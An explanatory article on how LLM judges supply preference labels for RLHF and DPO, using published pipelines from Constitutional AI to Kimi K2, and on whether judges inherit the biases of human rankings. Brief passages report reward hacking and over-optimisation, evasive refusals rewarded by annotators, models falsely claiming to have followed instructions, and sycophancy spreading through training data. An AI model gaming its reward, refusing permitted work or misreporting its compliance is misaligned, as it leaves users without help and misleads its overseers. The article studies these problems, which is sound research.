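# LLM judges as a source of preference data for training, and whether they share the weaknesses of human rankings

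## How judgements of answers become training data

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, and much of this phase relies on judgements about which answers are better than others. People once made most of these judgements, but other language models now make many of them. A model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade the outputs of language models is called an LLM judge.

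The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows what post-training changes. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

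Post-training combines several methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates good example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is right, as it can for many mathematics problems. Judgements of quality matter most when a request has no single correct answer to imitate and no program can check the result, as with tone, clarity, helpfulness and harmlessness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, note that asking people to judge answers is also practical, because comparing two candidates is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

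### The steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that already follows instructions. The developer samples two or more answers to a prompt from the model. Annotators can then rate each answer on its own, for example from 1 to 5, or rank the answers by choosing the best one. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings and keep any ratings as supplementary information. Some interfaces also let annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale between two answers, but the researchers reduced each judgement to a simple choice of one answer before training.

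This step produces preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred its answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been accuracy, caution or the fuller reply. The preferred answer isn't necessarily correct, because both answers in a pair can be wrong, and the label then marks the less bad one.

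Rankings of more than two answers are split into pairs. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

The developer next fits a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model with a new output layer, which gives any answer a single number, r, for its quality. Annotators never supply that number, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

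P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. As the gap between the rewards grows, the chance that the answer with the higher reward wins rises towards 100%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction. A reward of 3 therefore has meaning only when compared with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

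Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices in the data. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The logarithm is natural. The loss approaches zero when the reward model scores the preferred answer far above the other, and grows when it scores the preferred answer lower.

In the last step the language model itself changes. It generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually maximise the following quantity:

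average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty on it. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because a reward model only imperfectly approximates the preferences behind it, and a language model under strong optimisation can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's flaws without being any better.

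Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution of this penalised objective, in which an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for both answers in a pair and so cancels. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the loss above.

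### An LLM judge in the annotator's place

None of these formulas contains a term for who made the choice, so a developer can replace the human annotator with an LLM judge and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Preference pairs labelled by a model instead of a person are called synthetic preference data. The full procedure is then called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term Anthropic introduced with its Constitutional AI method.

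A judge can evaluate answers in three main ways. It can rate one answer by giving it a score, rank two or more answers by choosing the best, or check an answer against each criterion in a written list, called a rubric.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of LLM judges, describes the practical drawbacks of ranking and rating. Ranking scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of things to compare. Rating avoids that problem but can miss subtle differences between two answers, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. With either method, the judge can be given a reference solution, which is useful for mathematics.

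Rubrics, which divide the judgement of an answer into smaller judgements, came into wider use for training in late 2024 and 2025. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Some of its ten criteria are hard rules that leave little discretion, such as whether the answer contains exactly five artifacts. Others are looser principles, such as whether the language is engaging, and these leave a good deal of discretion. A language model often writes the rubric too, usually a new one for each prompt. One template for science questions asks for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. The developer can combine the results into one reward.

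The prompt to a judge resembles the instructions to a human annotator. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a comparison of human and AI feedback by researchers at Google, built theirs from four parts:

- a preamble that describes the task;
- optionally, a few worked examples with their labels;
- the text and the two answers to judge;
- an ending that cues the verdict, such as "Preferred Response=".

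The preamble can be a page of criteria or just a question about which answer is better. The widely copied prompt from Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, explain its comparison briefly, and finish with a fixed code for the first answer, the second or a tie.

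*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) defines a judge as a model that reads a prompt and two answers, then generates text ending in one of a finite set of verdicts. Developers choose the set, which may contain only "A is better" and "B is better", or may also include a tie, an "unclear" option or several degrees of preference.

The developer can extract the verdict from the text of the judge's reply, using a short program that searches for the code or phrase the prompt asked for. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is brittle. "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" express the same choice, but a simple matching rule may catch only one of them. Some developers restrict the tokens the judge can produce so that its reply fits a fixed format.

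The alternative is to read the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible verdict token. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the verdict and rescaled them to sum to one. If a judge gives 0.48 to "1", 0.32 to "2" and the rest to other tokens, the soft label is [0.6, 0.4]. Since the order of the answers can sway a judge, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The same approach works for ratings. If a judge puts 30% on a score of 6, 50% on 7 and 20% on 8, the weighted score is 6.9.

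In some experiments, Lee and colleagues combined the two methods by having the judge write out its reasoning, adding that text to the prompt, and then reading the probabilities. Lambert reports that early pipelines compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, whereas a judge now more commonly explains its reasoning before selecting an answer. However long its reasoning, the judge ends by giving a preferred answer or a score, which Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) call "one small output" in *Opening LLM Judges*.

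### From a verdict to a loss

Suppose a judge rates two answers to the same prompt 7 and 6 out of 10. A typical pipeline stores the first answer as preferred and the second as rejected, and the reward model never receives the scores. The stored pair would be the same if the scores were 9 and 2. Some pipelines discard even more information. The UltraFeedback team, for example, paired the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

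The reward model then scores both answers on its own scale, which has no connection to the judge's ten points. Say it gives them 1.3 and 0.9, a gap of 0.4. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap into a predicted probability of sigmoid(0.4), or about 60%, that the preferred answer wins. The loss is −log(0.60), or about 0.51. Other gaps would give other losses for the same stored pair:

| Reward gap (preferred minus rejected) | Predicted chance that the preferred answer wins | Loss |
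|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 40% | 0.91 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |

A training step changes the reward model to widen the gap between the two rewards. The loss shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training on this pair always pushes the rewards further apart. Scores of 7 and 6 have the same effect as scores of 9 and 2.

Disagreement among human annotators restores some of the missing information. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the first answer and 40 prefer the second, the gap that best fits their labels is about 0.4. If 95 prefer the first, it is about 2.9. An LLM judge may supply much less of this variation. Developers often make verdicts more consistent by running judges at a sampling temperature of 0, which makes the model pick its most probable token each time. Judging two close answers 100 times can then produce 100 identical labels, which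 train the reward model to put a large gap between them.

Developers can keep more of the judgement. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on soft labels. With a label of [0.6, 0.4], the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 60%. A reward gap of 0.4 already gives a probability of about 60%, so training would barely change it. However, a soft label records how strongly the judge's probabilities favour one answer, not how much better that answer is. Meta's Llama 2 team used the size of the preference instead, by subtracting a margin from the reward gap in the loss. If the margin is the difference between the ratings, then at a gap of 0.4 the loss is 1.04 for the pair rated 7 and 6, and 6.60 for a pair rated 9 and 2. The team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements, and Lambert writes that reducing judgements to preferred and rejected is still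 the most common practice.

Judges can also provide a training signal without comparing pairs of answers. In a variant that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the judge's weighted score from 1 to 10 is rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and used as the reward during reinforcement learning. This preserves the difference between a 7 and a 6, but it also makes training depend on whether the judge uses its scale consistently.

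### Why developers turned to judges

The most obvious reason to use LLM judges is price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. At those rates, 100,000 labels cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a judge. Lee and colleagues estimated more conservatively that AI labelling was over ten times cheaper.

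Human labelling is also slow. In Lambert's account, a typical contract for human preference data delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and calibration takes up most of the early weeks. The delay matters because preference data tends to work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. Each round of training changes the model, so the developer then wants labels on its new answers. Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. An LLM judge can label new answers whenever the developer needs them, and in volumes that few organisations could buy from annotators.

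Human labels are still used, and Lambert reports that companies still see them as a substantial advantage. He offers the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data is the reverse.

Developers also use these judges to evaluate finished models, which is the use Zheng and colleagues studied. They wanted a substitute for human evaluation of chatbots, which they called "exceptionally slow and costly". Gu and colleagues likewise treat judging models and judging data as separate uses. The prompts can be identical, but errors have different consequences. Suppose a judge slightly favours long answers. In an evaluation, the error moves some models up a leaderboard and others down, but it doesn't change the models. In training, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning then produces a model that writes longer answers.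 A judge's record as an evaluator is therefore relevant to its use in training, but it is not enough to predict how a model trained on its labels will turn out.

An LLM judge in this pipeline usually does the task the annotator used to do, comparing answers or rating a single one. It has often learned from human judgements of this kind as well. Zheng and colleagues proposed models such as GPT-4 as stand-ins for human evaluators partly because many such models had already been through RLHF, and developers who train dedicated judges commonly reward them for matching a preference label that is treated as correct. Replacing the annotator might therefore preserve the weaknesses of human rankings and ratings, whether they come from the form of the question or from the human labels behind the judge. It might also remove some of them, or add faults that no panel of people would have. Which of these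 effects occur, and how much do they carry over to models trained on the judges' labels?

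## What published training pipelines use LLM judges for

Developers often include the instructions they gave the judge in their papers, so readers can compare them with the questions that human annotators used to answer. In the earliest large pipeline, the instructions and the questions were almost the same.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without human labels marking harmful answers. Human guidance about harm came from a short list of written principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

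In the first stage, which involved no rating or ranking, the researchers gave a helpful model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They told the model to criticise its answer against one principle and then rewrite it. After four rounds of this on each of 182,831 prompts, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

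The judge came in at the second stage. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Anthropic had previously asked crowdworkers to compare such answers, but the researchers now chose to "simply present the same task to an independent model". The judge's prompt contained, in order:

- a few worked examples of the labelling task;
- the conversation so far;
- one principle, drawn at random from a set of 16;
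- the two answers, marked (A) and (B);
- the words "The answer is:".

Under one principle, the judge had to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge was a pretrained model with no preference training. The researchers trained the reward model on soft labels, the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B", which worked much better than training on its choices alone. Drawing a new principle for each comparison also made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout.

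In a variant of the method, the judge wrote out its reasoning before it answered. The researchers used a model trained with RLHF for this because it wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually named a winner, which pushed the final probabilities close to 0 or 1, and models trained on those labels learned to give more extreme responses. To counter this, the researchers kept every label between 40% and 60%. This removed most of the judge's apparent confidence, since under the Bradley-Terry formula the best-fitting reward gap is about 3.9 for a label of 98% but only about 0.4 for a label of 60%.

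The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of its labels.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished models also found those trained on AI labels more harmless than those trained on Anthropic's earlier human labels for harm. The AI labels may not explain the whole difference, because these crowdworkers had different instructions from the earlier annotators. The earlier annotators had picked the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded evasive refusals. The later crowdworkers were told that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained its objection. Bai and colleagues suspect that this change lowered the scores of the model trained on human labels. Models trained on AI labels were still prone to over-optimisation.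 After too much training, they added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) published a dataset of ratings from an LLM judge to supply open-source developers, who had only small or narrow sets of human preferences. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which gave 255,864 answers.

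GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its instructions described what each score meant and required a reason for each rating. The researchers showed GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt at once to keep the scores consistent, so each score could depend on how the answer compared with the other three.

They also had GPT-4 give each answer a single overall score without seeing the other answers. To compare these scores with the aspect scores, they trained a reward model on each kind, along with some existing preference datasets, and measured how often it predicted human choices. The two models did about equally well on three test sets. On the fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on overall scores was right 62.0% of the time and the model trained on aspect scores 65.2%. The researchers offer two explanations for the difference,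 that GPT-4 scored each aspect separately and that it saw the answers together. Both conditions changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone predicted human choices 66.8% of the time on average, and adding existing human-labeled datasets raised this to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came on the three test sets whose training portions were added. On WebGPT, whose training portion was not added, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The added human labels seem to have helped the model predict what those particular groups of annotators preferred, with little benefit elsewhere.

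In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned the ratings into preference pairs for training a chat model. They averaged each answer's four ratings and paired the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three, because always using the lowest-scoring one would have given less variety and an easier training task.

Suppose GPT-4 gives four answers these ratings:

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
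|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |

Answer A is the preferred answer, and the rejected answer is drawn at random from the other three. If B is drawn, the stored pair marks it as worse than A, even though B is more honest. GPT-4 made 16 separate ratings, but the stored data keeps only one preference.

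The team trained a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these pairs with DPO. The resulting model, Zephyr, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. However, GPT-4 graded MT-Bench and had also labelled Zephyr's training data, so the score may partly reflect how well Zephyr had learned GPT-4's preferences. Llama 2 scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also graded. Zephyr was much worse than the leading proprietary models at mathematics and coding, and the team did not address safety.

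Tunstall and colleagues write that their method "requires no human annotation". This is true of the steps they carried out themselves, but their judge was GPT-4, which their results table lists as trained with RLHF, so human judgements had already shaped it. The main judge in Constitutional AI had no RLHF training, so it is less likely to have picked up annotators' habits from preference labels.

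### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

A year later, the research institute Ai2 scaled up the same design in *Tulu 3* (2024). GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on the four UltraFeedback aspects, and the team formed pairs the same way Tunstall and colleagues had. Some of the answers came from the model being trained. The full collection held 354,192 pairs. The team trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 of them and its 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302.

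The team also tested whether the choice of judge mattered. Five models labelled the same answers to 10,000 prompts, and the team trained a model on each set of labels. Average scores across a dozen benchmarks ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The gap is small, but most of the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, coding or other skills with known answers, so they would show little about differences in tone or style. The team did not include human labels in the comparison.

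Adding more comparisons of the same answers brought little benefit, but adding new prompts helped. UltraFeedback has four answers for each of its 64,000 prompts, and pairing them in every possible way gave 383,000 pairs. Training on all of these pairs worked about as well as training on one pair per prompt.

The team could check some of the judge's choices with code. It generated more than 66,000 pairs from prompts with explicit, verifiable constraints, and the preferred answer met those constraints in only about 26,000 pairs. In the other 60% or so, the judge had rated a non-compliant answer highest, perhaps because all four answers broke the instruction. Keeping only the pairs whose preferred answer complied raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average. The team used unfiltered pairs in its final data.

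Another 19,890 pairs had no judge, because the way the team built them determined which answer was worse. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the team used the answer to the altered prompt as the rejected answer to the original. These pairs improved instruction-following considerably.

Ai2 relied more on constructed pairs in its next major recipe, *Olmo 3* (2025). The researchers found that DPO helped only when the two answers differed clearly in quality. When a judge chooses among several good answers, the chosen and rejected answers may be too similar, so they lowered the quality of the rejected ones. These pairs, labelled by a GPT model, worked significantly better than the preference data for the previous version, OLMo 2.

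The second source of pairs in Olmo 3 was delta learning, which uses a simple rule instead of a judge. A stronger and a weaker model answer the same prompt, and the stronger model's answer automatically counts as preferred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a recipe of this kind, in which the preferred answers come from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. The Olmo researchers found that judged pairs and delta-learning pairs improved different skills and worked best together.

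Delta learning may not work equally well everywhere. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports several tests, using answers from the same two Qwen3 models, in which average benchmark scores changed by less than 1% and sometimes fell. Leaving out the judge also doesn't guarantee clean data. The study of sycophantic agreement found that a habit of agreeing with the user can pass to a new model through preference pairs even when their content is neutral.

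In both parts of the Olmo 3 data, the preferred answer was also often the longer one. It was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs where the stronger model's answer was preferred automatically. A model trained on either part could therefore learn to write longer answers, whether or not the judge was biased towards length.

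### Kimi K2 and judges inside reinforcement learning

Ai2's pipelines collected their labels before preference training began, but the Chinese laboratory Moonshot uses a judge during reinforcement learning, as *Kimi K2* (2025) describes. Programs and tests score answers in mathematics, logic and coding. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 judges its own answers, much as self-rewarding models do.

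The critic compares the answers to a prompt in pairs, using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, and prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well without giving better answers. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, and the prescriptive ones forbid opening an answer with praise. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but the critic otherwise weighs them against what the report calls its "internal priors", rather than simply counting the criteria met.

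Training then uses each answer's reward relative to the others. For K answers to the same prompt, the loss is:

loss = average over the K answers of [r − r̄ − τ × log(p_new / p_old)]²

Here r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the group, and p_new and p_old are the answer's probabilities under the model being trained and its previous version. The constant τ limits how far the probabilities move. The loss is smallest when the logarithm equals (r − r̄) / τ, so answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between rewards count, so training favours the best answer in a group even when all of them are poor.

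Moonshot first trained the critic on a mix of open-source and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, it keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, expecting the improvement in judgement to carry over to subjective tasks. The company reports gains in areas such as creative writing and understanding what users want, but it credits them to the whole system. Learning to recognise correct mathematics may not have made the critic better at judging stories.

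Other judges in the same pipeline have narrower tasks. One checks simulated attempts to use software tools against a rubric, and only the successful attempts go into the training data. Another looks for factual claims that the supplied text doesn't support. A third, used in safety training, gives a yes or no verdict on whether a hostile prompt got past the model's safeguards. Moonshot also added a check for answers in which the model falsely claims to have followed an instruction.

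Judges that filter data this way can use criteria taken from preference labelling that don't suit the task. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* that such filters typically assess helpfulness, instruction-following and truthfulness, and they cite UltraFeedback as the model for this. A judge using those criteria doesn't check an answer against its source passage. The researchers tested both approaches on 3,507 examples with known labels for faithfulness to a source. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of relevant cases found with the share of findings that are right, and has a maximum of 1. Their largest judge scored 0.18 with the general quality question and 0.61 when it checked claims against the source. Depending on the judge, between 55% and 86% of the faithful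 answers failed the general test.

### How much of the question changed

The table covers the pipelines whose judging arrangements their developers describe in some detail.

| Pipeline | Date | Judge | What the judge does | Number of labels | Human preference data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Pretrained language model | Ranks two answers under a written principle | 182,831 comparisons | 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness |
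| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | GPT-4 | Rates four answers on four aspects | 255,864 answers rated, giving 340,025 pairs | None in the dataset; the main reward model also used human datasets |
| Zephyr | October 2023 | GPT-4, through UltraFeedback | Same ratings, turned into pairs | About 64,000 pairs | None |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | GPT-4o | Rates four answers on four aspects | 354,192 pairs, 19,890 of them built without a judge | None in the final pairs |
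| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Kimi K2 itself | Ranks answers in pairs, using rubrics | No figure in the account of the critic | Preference datasets for the critic, labellers not identified; human-written rubrics |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | A GPT model for one part, none for the other | Labels pairs in the judged part | One judged set and one unjudged set | None in these two sets |

For preference labels, LLM judges have mostly replaced the annotator without changing the question the annotator was asked. Constitutional AI gave its judge the crowdworkers' task with a principle added. UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 did change the question, by splitting one overall rating into four with written standards, but the pipelines then averaged the four ratings and kept only which answer scored higher. Kimi K2's critic has far more guidance than a typical annotator had in 2022, but it still compares two answers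 at a time.

The claim fails for several other parts of these pipelines. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, the model learned from answers improved through written criticism, without any ranking. Delta learning and Tülu 3's altered prompts produce pairs without any judgment of which answer is better. Moonshot's filters check whether an answer passes a particular test. Distortions from rating or ranking answers can't enter at these points, though other faults can. But the unjudged pairs go through the same DPO loss as the rest, so they still have some of the limits of rankings.

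### What the leading laboratories still buy from people

Four of the six pipelines in the table used no human preference labels in their main preference data. Lambert, a co-author of Zephyr, warns against assuming that the industry works the same way. He points to many academic results in which synthetic preference data replaced human data and the models still scored well. Early studies found this mainly on chat tasks. Later work with broader tests, including some reasoning, got the best results by sending difficult cases to people and most of the rest to a judge. *Synthetic Data*, a summary of Lambert's chapter by its publisher, Manning, also lists sensitive cases among those that go to people.

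According to Lambert, companies see human preference data as a "substantial moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. He expects teams to start with AI feedback and larger operations to eventually add human feedback. One possible reason is that human data gives finer control over a product's behavior or a model's personality, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied this. He also knows of no study of the best balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks.

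Lambert reports that NVIDIA trained several of its Nemotron models on a mixture of human preferences, collected through Scale AI, and feedback from language models. HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset, has about 40,500 labelled comparisons, each with feedback and an analysis written by a person. *RRC* (2026) used those written explanations to train reward models that generate their own reasoning before giving a verdict. The human data is used to train the judge, which then supplies more feedback than annotators could.

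Closed laboratories publish less detail. Lambert writes that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models and has updated the constitution since 2022. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It also trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to written safety policies. These documents describe the standards a company wants its models to meet, but not how a judge applies them, how many labels it produces, or how often a person overrules it.

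Open-weight developers also leave gaps in their published accounts. In its account of the Kimi K2 critic, Moonshot does not say whether people or models labelled the preference datasets that first trained it. The launch page for Kimi K3, K2's much larger successor, left training details to a separate technical report (Kimi, 2026). Lambert's history of training recipes uses DeepSeek R1 mainly as an example of scaling up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not involve a preference judge.

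Companies' continued spending on human data suggests that they expect it to help, but does not show which faults the data prevents. They might buy it for a few difficult domains, to evaluate their models, or to train a better judge. Published recipes are also limited evidence about LLM judges, because developers tend to publish the combinations that worked and usually change the prompts, the answers and the judge from one version to the next. For example, when the Tülu 3 team took prompts from three existing preference datasets and generated new answers and labels for them, models trained on the new data did better. The improvement could have come from better answers, better labels or both.

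## The argument that an LLM judge keeps the limits of rankings and ratings

Most published pipelines that use LLM judges replaced the annotator and kept the annotator's question. A critic can argue that they kept the annotator's errors as well. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Asking for a rating or a ranking distorts the quality or preference that the developer wants to measure.
2. Pipelines with LLM judges still ask for ratings and rankings.
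3. LLM judges also learned from human ratings and rankings.
4. Replacing the annotator with a judge therefore doesn't remove the distortion.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, though they write mainly about judges as evaluators. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, which is weak support if the human scores were doubtful. Their example is SummEval, a widely used collection of summaries whose annotators saw five summaries together and rated each from 1 to 5. Later studies tested judges against those ratings but had them score one summary alone or choose between two. These studies also used different scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and different definitions of fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that LLM judges "reproduce and exacerbate" the existing problems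 of evaluation and add new ones.

High agreement with human labels can't show that training data from an LLM judge is free of the faults in those labels, because a judge that reproduced every fault would agree with the labels perfectly.

The second premise is true of most preference labels in published pipelines. The other two premises need separate evidence, and whether the conclusion follows depends on where a distortion comes from.

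### Three sources of weakness

Suppose a judge tends to choose the longer of two answers. The tendency could have any of these sources:

| Source | Definition | How it could favour long answers | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format effect | A distortion that comes from how the developer puts the question, whoever answers it | Side by side, the longer answer looks more thorough | A different question |
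| Learned bias | A tendency that the judge took on from human-labelled training data | Annotators chose longer answers, and the judge learned to do the same | Better labels |
| Judge-specific bias | A tendency of LLM judges that a panel of people does not have | The judge favours length where people would not | A different judge, or people |

The argument covers format effects and learned biases, both of which a new annotator could inherit. A bias specific to the judge would be an additional fault. To tell the three apart, researchers have to ask the judge and people the same question, and also ask both a different one.

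The premise about learning from people has some support. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes how developers automate preference labelling by having people label an initial set of comparisons, then training a model on that set to label the rest. The model can also learn people's biases from their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) counted how often certain bias features appeared in the answers that people had chosen and rejected in 2,500 training examples, and compared this with the choices of preference models. A model may amplify even a modest link between a feature and the human labels into a strong preference.

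LLM judges also share some human attitudes unrelated to chatbots. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native speakers gave lower ratings to emails by non-native writers. The difference was largest for fluency and about half as large for the writer's status. All six LLM judges also rated the non-native emails lower, with no information about who wrote them, although the models' attitudes were partly weaker than the native speakers'.

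However, a judge need not have learned such attitudes from preference labels. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that three human reasoning biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that when models were fine-tuned on different instruction datasets, their cognitive biases still depended mostly on the pretrained model. The two findings are compatible if pretraining supplies most of a bias and later training affects how strongly it shows. A judge could then pick up human tendencies from ordinary text, and better preference labels might not remove them. The main judge in Constitutional AI, which had no preference training, could have had them too.

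### What people's ratings and rankings measure

The first premise comes from behavioural science. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply sixty years of that research to RLHF in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that annotators' responses often don't reflect genuine preferences, especially on questions of value, but accept that annotators probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

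Sometimes the annotator has no opinion. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results can change a lot when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option. Annotators who must choose between A and B don't have that option.

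In other cases people form a preference only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. This is called a constructed preference. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. They also show preference reversals, choosing A over B directly but giving B the higher score on a numerical scale. Reversals matter for pipelines such as UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, which turn ratings into preference pairs as though ratings and direct choices were interchangeable. When a reversal occurs, the stored pair depends on whether the developer asked for ratings or a direct choice.

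Annotators can also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the difference.

A developer can reply that a judge works under a written principle and applies one reading throughout, but human annotators can use written principles too. Lambert cites work from 2022 in which principles made human judgements more accurate. Judges also don't reliably stick to the principle. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges often substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt, and confuse separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. If a single judge misreads "helpful", the misreading affects every label in the dataset.

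Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent responses in two datasets that use scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored models' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers paired similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 19.9% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of the 673 in PluriHarms.

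The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret. Its 673 observations come from 100 annotators and only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are a better test. For those pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of observations and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator scored a request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

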